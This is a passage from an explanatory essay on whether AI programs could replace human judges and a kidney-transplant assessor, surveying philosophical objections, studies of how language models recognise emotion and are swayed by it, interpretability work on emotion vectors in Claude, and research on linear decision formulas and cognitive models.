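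The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics say this assumes what he needs to prove, because a second mind could then exist in his head without his knowing.

Searle extended the point to simulated brains. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and that a simulation of love or pain need not be the real thing either. But he also believed that physical brains cause minds, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He could therefore accept all three premises, which imply only that a simulation would reach the assessor's verdicts.

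A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a recommendation is more like a calculator's answer, which is just as real when the calculator is simulated. If a simulated assessor recommends B, B can actually receive the kidney. Results from the card players with prefrontal damage suggest that people need emotional reactions to act well on what they know, but they don't show that a program would need to feel anything, because another mechanism might serve the same purpose.

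An accurate simulation of an assessor's brain would probably reach the same verdict even if it didn't feel pity. If the feeling of pity affects what happens in the assessor's brain, the simulation has to include those effects, and they will influence its verdict. If the feeling has no effects, the assessor's own verdict never depended on it.

But people sometimes want more from a judge than the right verdict. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, wrote in the online journal Jotwell in 2019 that a robot might look remorseful on its way to jail, but would only be simulating human emotion. A patient who is refused a kidney may likewise want the person who decided to feel sorry about it. If Searle is right, a program alone could not feel sorry, however good its recommendations were.

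### Finding the program

Someone could soundly argue that the program exists without knowing how to find it. Minsky similarly noted that trying things at random works eventually, but that nobody would call it intelligent if it took "a million billion trillion years". Developers cannot copy the program from the assessor's brain either, because no instrument can record the full state of a living brain. In practice, they have to work from what assessors say and decide.

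If a file contained only ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible files. A rule assigns "recommend" or "do not recommend" to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Suppose the assessor follows one of them. After the assessor has decided 100 different files, about 1.4 × 10²⁷⁸ rules still fit every decision. For any file the assessor has not yet seen, exactly half of those remaining rules give "recommend".

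The learner therefore cannot use the record to judge a new file without adding an assumption, such as that similar files get similar verdicts. That assumption requires a definition of "similar". Dreyfus discusses an argument by Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition, that every pair of objects has the same number of properties in common.

To illustrate the result, suppose there are four kinds of patient, with or without children and with a long or short wait. If every possible group of these kinds counts as a property, including odd ones such as "has children or a long wait, but not both", there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, and any two different kinds of patient share exactly four. A parent with a long wait then has as much in common with a childless patient with a short wait as with a parent with a short wait. People see the two parents as more alike only because they consider some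 properties more important than others.

Watanabe thought that people's values supply this sense of importance and that a machine could never reach the source of those values. Dreyfus wrote of concerns rather than values, but he also traced relevance to human life. A learning program gets its sense of importance from its design and training data, and the success of language models shows that human writing supplies much of it. Even so, a program whose priorities differ from the assessor's could match every past decision and still judge the next patient differently from the assessor.

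Engineers can improve a program's starting assumptions, and more varied cases will expose some of the bad ones. Other gaps may remain however many verdicts developers collect, because verdicts alone do not reveal the values behind them. Even if the argument from physics is right, a hospital could not use a simulation that needed a warehouse of computers for each case.

### Whether the judge must be someone who could be judged

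If developers did find the program, and its verdicts matched those of the best human judges, the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson would still object to its deciding criminal cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they wanted a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. They based it on role-reversibility, their term for the principle that people who make decisions in a democracy should themselves be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions.

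The argument's main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". The defendant can see the trial as something citizens do to one another under rules they have imposed on themselves. Pasquale, who supports the argument, adds that people are owed a hearing before someone who can grasp the boredom and violence of prison or the shame of a conviction. Even a program that gives the same sentence as a good judge cannot stand in the defendant's place, because it cannot go to prison.

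The kidney assessor passes this test, since anyone's kidneys may fail. Some human judges pass it less clearly. A judge who is a citizen will never face deportation as a foreigner, and a man who rules on a dispute about pregnancy will never be pregnant. Defenders of the principle can reply that such judges are still subject to the law in general and know what it is to be at the mercy of others. This reply makes role-reversibility a matter of degree, and doesn't settle how much of it a fair judgement needs.

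The principle does not exclude machines permanently. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They take a harder line in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), where they argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. If the argument from physics is right, a simulated judge could reduce exactly the sentences a merciful judge reduces. To maintain that this would not be mercy, they have to hold that mercy requires one vulnerable person to spare another, as well as a lighter sentence.

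In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be role-reversible but doubts that AI judges need to be. He sees role-reversibility as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the point is to stop judges from imposing burdens that they will never bear themselves, elected citizens could set the program's sentencing limits and remain subject to them. This reply fails if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own objection to AI judges, that they decide for the wrong kind of reason, does not depend on role-reversibility.

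In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues for assessing a judge by its opinions rather than by what it is like. He proposes a competition in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. He would consider the program good enough for the job if it did at least as well as the average judge. He measures success by persuasion, because experts disagree about which legal results are correct but can each say whether an opinion has convinced them.

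The program would write the best opinion for every possible result, estimate how persuasive each one was and choose the one with the highest score. If its opinion in favour of patient A scored 0.6 and its opinion in favour of patient B scored 0.7, it would recommend B. Volokh admits that the opinion might not describe how the program reached its decision. He thinks the same is often true of human judges, who cannot always tell why they believed a witness or exercised their discretion as they did.

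Volokh answers the objection that a computer has no compassion by distinguishing compassionate judgments from compassionate judges. The panel can be asked which decisions are the most compassionate, and it may choose the program's. A translation of a poem can move its readers even if the software that produced it feels nothing. He says we should have no preference between a human judge and a black box that always gave the same decisions.

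Persuasiveness is a risky measure of a decision's quality, because a gifted writer can make a poor decision convincing. Volokh relies on panels of retired judges to see through bad arguments, since they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates. Showing them the best opinion for each side would also help. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object to the black box even if the panels preferred its opinions every time.

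Weizenbaum raised a related worry about responsibility in 1972. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Volokh's program would at least give reasons that a losing party could dispute. The program would not itself make anyone responsible for those reasons, but a legal system could hold the officials who chose it responsible.

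The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, says that AI may assist judges but that final decisions must remain a human activity. Paar's 2026 argument against AI judges rests partly on the judiciary's role in a democracy. Volokh himself allows for exceptions. He would consider letting criminal defendants insist on human jurors, and suggests that a council of humans could review the few constitutional cases that depend most on a society's deepest values.

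However, a human signature might not be enough. Pasquale thinks it is inadequate for people to be functionaries who gather data for machines with more authority. By that standard, an assessor who signs whatever the program recommends has not judged the case. To judge it, the assessor would have to read both files and be free to give the kidney to the other patient.

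## How language models represent emotion and respond to it

An assessor checking a program's recommendation needs to know what the program did with the emotional parts of the file. Suppose patient B writes that the children run to the window whenever an ambulance passes. A language model might recognise that the children are afraid, keep a representation of that fear in its internal values as it reads the rest of the file, and recommend B because of it. Researchers have studied these abilities separately, and a model can have one without the others.

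### Recognising an emotion

Tests of emotional intelligence describe a situation and offer several answers. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief fits best because something bad has ended.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original trials.

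| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion someone feels, or what caused it | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone feels in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| How to think about one's own distress at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since those for three of the tests are online, but memory probably doesn't fully explain their scores. The models did best on the test about one's own distress, whose questions are under copyright, and ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests. In trials with 467 people, the new questions were about as hard overall as the old ones. Other raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the originals.

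The models had another advantage because the right answers came from experts or psychological theories, and the students who made up most of the human samples had read far less psychology than the models were trained on.

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, used the majority's answer as the standard instead. They built 1,280 questions out of appraisals. In one story, Amy wants to go to the local state college, while her parents prefer a private one. The task is to infer what she feels, given the colleges' decisions and whether she thinks she could influence them. If she gets her wish, appraisal theory predicts joy if she thought she had some influence and gratitude if she thought she had none. If she doesn't, it predicts frustration in the first case and disappointment in the second. Other questions give Amy's emotion, and the task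 is to infer what she wanted or what happened.

The researchers put the questions to 567 people and three models. In the stories about goals and control, people chose the majority's emotion 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%, where guessing would give 25%. Claude was better than the average person at judging whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) but worse at judging whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%, where guessing would give 50%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores by 6.9 percentage points overall.

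A model that beats the average person on this measure gives the typical answer more reliably, which may not help with a patient whose reactions are unusual. A model's score also depends on who sets the correct answers. In the stories about safety and surprise, individual people matched the majority's choice of emotion 69% of the time, while the emotion predicted by theory matched it only 41% of the time. A model could therefore do well on a test scored by theory and still misjudge how most people would feel.

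Models have done worse on harder tests. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of the emotions that people showed openly but 32% of those they hid. The best model on hidden emotions in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified only 38%. The best score for hidden emotions in Chinese was 58%.

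In one test item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without suggesting improvements, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models interpreted the question as a sign of grievance. The answer key listed aversion or dissatisfaction, because the junior colleague was pushing back. Some people would dispute that answer, which is a problem for any test of unstated feelings.

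Models that recognised emotions well did not always respond well to them. GPT-5 had one of the best scores for recognition, but Lv and colleagues ranked its replies in emotional conversations eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. One user had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao described the hurt she had not expressed. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to communicate. Kimi K2 ranked first for conversation in English despite recognising fewer emotions than GPT-5. A warm manner, which developers can train into a model, is therefore poor evidence that the model has understood the person.

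Newer models still have difficulty with real conversations. *AttuneBench* (2026) compared eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their overall scores fell between 50.1 and 54.3. Ten of them scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on naming emotions, where 1 means naming exactly the right ones.

The models also had to predict which replies people would prefer. Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred reply from a pair 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models' rankings of the replies had a slight negative correlation with people's rankings, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was negligible (−0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1). These results are much weaker than the 81% scored on a multiple-choice test, where somebody has already picked out the relevant facts and listed the possible emotions.

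### Emotion vectors in Claude

A model could name the right emotion and make no further use of it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by their employer, Anthropic. As a language model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its many layers. The researchers extracted a pattern of activations for each emotion in five steps:

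1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results across all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.
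5. They removed the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral texts.

They call the remaining list of numbers an emotion vector. In a simplified example of the subtraction in step 4, with three emotions and three numbers for each, the average across the emotions is (6, 3, 3).

| Emotion | Average activations | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (6, 5, 1) | (0, 2, −2) |
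| Calm | (6, 1, 2) | (0, −2, −1) |
| Sad | (6, 3, 6) | (0, 0, 3) |

The first number is the same for every emotion, perhaps because all the texts are short stories, so it can be ignored. The other two numbers show how each emotion differs from the rest.

The researchers could then measure how strongly a new text activated each vector. A message from someone whose dog had died that morning activated the "sad" vector, although the message didn't name the emotion. In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The words stayed the same, so the vectors were responding to what the message meant.

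To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer from every pair, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Each win raises a player's score, and beating a stronger opponent raises it more. On the usual scale, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent is expected to win a share of their games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is half if the players are level.

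Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Scores tended to rise with activation of the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and fall with activation of the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

These correlations could have arisen even if the vectors had no influence on Claude's preferences, so the researchers tested for influence directly. They added an emotion vector to Claude's activations while it read activities from one half of the set, and changed nothing for the other half. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile". Across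 the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most strongly with Claude's preferences also tended to shift them most.

The intervention is good evidence that the vectors help cause the choices. Like Damasio's somatic markers, they make an option more or less appealing, but without involving a body. However, the researchers added the vectors at half the typical size of the model's activations, and an ordinary case file might have a much weaker effect. They also measured what Claude would prefer to do, not how it would judge someone else's case.

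The researchers say that their findings do not imply subjective experience of emotion. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), repeats that the study does not show whether language models feel anything. In Picard's terms, the study found that emotion affects other processes but did not establish whether the models have emotional experience.

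The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than a lasting mood, so they may reflect a character's fear during a story and then change when it ends. The model can still track somebody's emotional state by looking back at earlier text, without staying in an emotional state itself. Anthropic reports that Claude acquired the vectors when it learned to predict human writing, and that later training made some, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", more active and others, such as "enthusiastic", less active.

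The same method could help an assessor find out why a model recommended B. Researchers could extract a vector for pity, see whether the line about the children activates it, and subtract it while the model reads that line. If the recommendation switched to A, the original recommendation had depended on the representation of pity. If it stayed with B, the recommendation might have been based on the years of waiting, or the model might have given weight to the children in some other way.

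### Emotion words and moral verdicts

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether naming an emotion changes a model's moral verdict. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a person was buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and added each to a separate copy of the sentence, such as "Feeling joy, I am buying" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying." Seven models rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

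Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, you can reasonably expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A reversal occurs when an added emotion changes which pair gets the higher average rating. This would happen if the average for the reasonable claims fell from 5.5 to 4 while the average for the unreasonable ones rose from 3 to 4.5.

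In the table, the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of internal values.

| Rater | Shift with a positive emotion | Shift with a negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
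| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

The smallest models shifted most. Most of the models marked people down for negative emotions, but the human raters, who judged 100 of the situations, did not. Saim and Jiang conclude that models respond to emotion in a systematic way that people do not. Four raters are too few to establish that, and they disagreed. A negative emotion lowered one rater's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. Ignoring direction, the average shifts for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were no larger than the human ones, so the table gives little reason to think that the strongest models are much more easily swayed than people.

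The instructions may also have exaggerated the shifts. The prompt presented all three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability. This could lead a model to look for a difference even where it would normally have ignored the emotion.

Some shifts in the ratings are reasonable. Remorse raised the ratings given by most models and all four people, probably because it suggests that the person recognises a wrong. Some sentences began "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which gives the emotion as the motive, and people commonly consider motives when they judge an action. Saim and Jiang meant the emotions to be separate from the action, but a reader could reasonably connect them.

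Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a cleaner test of incidental emotion by placing an unrelated short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral choice. Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the moral action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In one small Llama model, the probability of choosing the moral action fell by more than 30% on average, even though the right choice was obvious.

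Emotion explains only part of that drop. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered this model's score, and across all the models the largest difference between an unpleasant story and a neutral one was a little over 10%. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four model families tested, showed no statistically significant shift when it judged other people's behaviour. Unrelated text placed before a file can affect a model's judgement, at least in small models, much as a quarrel at breakfast can affect a person's judgement at work.

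### Missing some emotions and overreacting to others

An earlier study of the same Reddit forum seems to contradict Saim and Jiang. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected verdicts and explanations from seven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, on 10,826 posts. They used other language models to label the moral themes in each explanation. The seven models mentioned feelings less often than any of the other five themes, and less often than the Reddit users did.

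In one Reddit post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sister to go into a shop and buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, because she was too embarrassed to ask for it. The sister refused because she thought the 18-year-old should learn to talk to people. The top comment condemned the refusal, saying that a lesson in confidence was not worth the risk of an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-4's response found nobody at fault, and Claude Haiku's suggested that the refusal might help the 18-year-old become more independent. Both responses discussed her anxiety, which the post mentions by name, but not how frightened someone who needs emergency contraception might be.

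Both findings can be true because a model may often miss an emotion it has to infer and still give too much weight to one that is stated. Readers have to infer an emotion from a detail in the post about Plan B, whereas "Feeling remorse" names one. In a hypothetical case, a model detects an unstated emotion two times out of ten and changes its rating by 1 point each time, while people detect it eight times out of ten and change theirs by 0.4 points. In this case, both always detect a stated emotion.

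| | Average change, emotion unstated | Average change, emotion named |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 1 |
| People | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.4 |

A researcher would find that the model responds too little if all the cases left emotions unstated, but too much if emotion words were added.

Other results fit this explanation. The models that Lv and colleagues tested were much worse at recognising hidden emotions than open ones. The models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study seldom mentioned feelings, but their verdicts differed most when they did. Claude Haiku was nearly 30% less likely to clear the post's writer when it mentioned feelings in explaining its verdict. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because feelings come up more often in posts where the writer has hurt someone. The explanation also remains untested, because the two studies used different models. A direct test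 would give the same models each situation twice, once with the emotion named and once with only the details that imply it, and compare the shifts in their judgements with those of a large group of people.

Such a test would have to keep the wording of the question constant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 newer posts from the forum without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts of four models, about the same share as changed when the models were given identical text again. Changing the point of view or the style of narration, such as by telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more. The researchers tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions into a separate message, and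 giving no instructions, and a model reached the same verdict all three times in only 36% of cases.

The kidney assessor could therefore give two patients in the same position different recommendations because of how they write. If A's letter says "I am terrified" and B's mentions only that the children run to the window, a model that responds mainly to named emotions would favour A. A hospital could check for this by rewriting each letter in the other's style and running the model again. If the recommendation changed, engineers could rewrite every file in the same neutral form, or train the model on pairs of letters that differ only in style.

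Neutral rewriting might also remove the detail about the window. Engineers could reduce that risk by training models to notice what such details imply. But they could not work out from the letters alone how much the children's fear should count. Copying people would not settle that either, because four people reading the same sentences could not agree on whether a negative emotion made an action better or worse.

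## How several considerations are combined into one verdict

An assessor who has decided how much a child's fear matters must still combine it with everything else in the two files. The simplest method is an additive model, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. For a patient who would gain *g* years, has waited *t* years and has *c* children:

score = *w*₁*g* + *w*₂*t* + *w*₃*c*

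If each weight is 1, patient A scores 12 + 1 + 0 = 13 and patient B scores 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, so B gets the kidney.

Another assessor might instead follow a threshold rule, under which anyone who has waited more than three years goes first. This rule also puts B first. If B would gain only 4 years, however, the additive model puts A first by 13 to 10, while the threshold rule still puts B first. A developer who had seen only the original case could not tell which procedure the assessor used. More cases would help only if the two procedures gave different verdicts on some of them.

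The weights also depend on the units. If the file gave waiting time in months and its weight stayed at 1, B would win by 58 to 24. A weight of 1 for each year waited therefore already treats a year of waiting as worth a year of life.

### How people say they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices.

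Some participants gave each patient points, much as the additive model does. But half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts first. One treated dependants as a yes-or-no factor, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Another looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependants only if the years were close. A third gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar. An additive model with fixed weights cannot represent any of these three approaches exactly.

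When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights came closest to their own, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. During the interview, four changed their minds about what mattered. People's accounts of how they decide are therefore useful evidence, but a programmer could not turn them directly into an algorithm.

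### Simple formulas against experts

An additive formula may describe human thinking badly and still predict better than people do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of experts and formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every comparison.

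They also summarise a later analysis of 136 studies, which covered medical diagnosis, parole, success at work and other subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and the other 64 showed little difference. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

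A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can even be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an additive formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the hospitals' diagnoses, and then compared the psychologists and their formulas with those diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The formula did better than its psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases.

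Goldberg attributed the formula's advantage to keeping the psychologist's usual weights while dropping random variation, such as the effect of a bad day. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removes much of this variation, and the average did better still, at 0.35. Neither method corrects a mistake that the psychologists share.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes then tested how much the weights matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), he compared experts with several kinds of formula. Some used weights that were random except for whether each fact counted for or against. Others gave every fact the same weight, after rescaling the facts to comparable units. The table shows how well each method's answers correlated with the true ones. The last column is for weights that a computer fitted to known outcomes and then applied to new cases.

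| Task | Experts | Formulas imitating experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
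| Value of a drawn ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights did better than the experts every time. This is possible because formulas with different weights often give similar results. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and vary equally, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did.

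The ellipses show that it is risky to infer a procedure from its results. The experimenters scored each ellipse for size, shape and greyness (*i*, *j* and *k*), and calculated its value as *ij* + *jk* + *ik*. This rule is not additive, since scores of 3, 3 and 3 give a value of 27, while 1, 4 and 4 give 24, although both sets add up to 9. Yet simple addition gave results that correlated at 0.97 with the true values. Psychologists call such a formula "paramorphic", meaning that it simulates a judgement without following the steps that produced it.

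### A good prediction can leave the values open

Bail is a more recent test with higher stakes. American judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home, which depends on predicting what each defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done at home. One solution relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the researchers could take the people lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose some of them to jail, and compare the results with those of stricter judges. In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

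A judge may care about more than the total amount of crime. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two such concerns and found that violent crime and racial disparities could fall along with total crime. But a judge might also release a slightly riskier defendant because her children would otherwise go into care. The algorithm would count that decision as a bad prediction, although it reflected a different view of what matters.

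All these comparisons rely on an outcome that somebody could check later, such as a diagnosis, a grade or an arrest. A transplant formula could likewise predict how many years each patient would gain, and a hospital could eventually check its accuracy. But no later outcome will show whether A's four extra years of life outweigh B's three extra years of waiting.

Dawes gives an example of keeping the two questions apart. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet, which civil liberties groups opposed as too destructive. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from firing back, with little risk of serious injury or harm to bystanders.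 They could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

In the bullet case, the choice depended mostly on the facts. The researchers ruled out every bullet that another matched or beat on both effectiveness and safety, which left only eight. Any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight, and the chosen bullet was both more effective and safer than the old one. The kidney case is harder because neither patient is ahead on everything, so the choice depends entirely on the weights.

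### Modelling the procedure itself

If agreement with past verdicts is weak evidence about a procedure, a developer could try to model the procedure directly. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model with two stages, based on habits people had described in the interviews. It first edits each fact, for example by reducing the number of children to "some" or "none". It then adds up the edited values and turns the difference between the patients into a probability:

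P(A is chosen over B) = σ(Σ [*h*ᵢ(Aᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here *h*ᵢ is the editing function for fact *i*, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. If every editing function multiplies by a fixed weight, the result is the ordinary additive model. An editing function can also depend on another fact. For example, years of life might count only for patients without children.

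The researchers tested the model on simulated people whose rules they had written. One rule gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to each patient with dependants and a point to each patient who had waited more than six years. The researchers added random noise to the difference between the two patients' points. Under this rule, A and B get one point each, so each is equally likely to be chosen. If B had waited seven years, B would have two points to A's one and would be chosen about 84% of the time. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds for both dependants and waiting from such choices. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices, against 74% for logistic regression, which is an additive model that produces probabilities.

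They also fitted a separate model to each of 55 real people, 15 in one study and 40 in another. The two-stage model correctly predicted 90% of their new choices in both studies, while logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%. In one participant's two-stage model, having any dependants mattered far more than how many, and years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants. This model was right 78% of the time, and logistic regression was right 76% of the time for the same person.

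The gain in accuracy is tiny, as expected from the ellipses. The case for the two-stage model therefore depends on whether it correctly describes the procedure people follow. The researchers knew whether it did for the simulated people, but nobody knows for the real participant. Someone could test this by showing the participant pairs of patients on which the two models disagree, or by asking whether they recognise the description. Cousins and colleagues say that such studies are still needed. They also built the model on conditions that an ideal decision would meet, such as ignoring the order in which the patients appear. People sometimes break these conditions, so the model may be closer to how a person would like to decide than to how they actually decide.

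### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues took the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), assuming almost nothing about the procedure. They further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on records of psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The records covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, learned to predict each person's next choice.

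Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the work. It also worked for people whose data it had not seen, for familiar tasks presented with a new story, and for some entirely new kinds of task. In a test where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was last rewarded, it produced a similar mixture of the two strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges this result but denies that such results explain human thinking.

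The critics' main complaint is that Centaur contains no theory of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans had produced them. Science (2025) reported other critics' findings that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. In January 2026, Wei Liu and Nai Ding argued in a study covered by Live Science that Centaur does not base its answers on what the questions mean.

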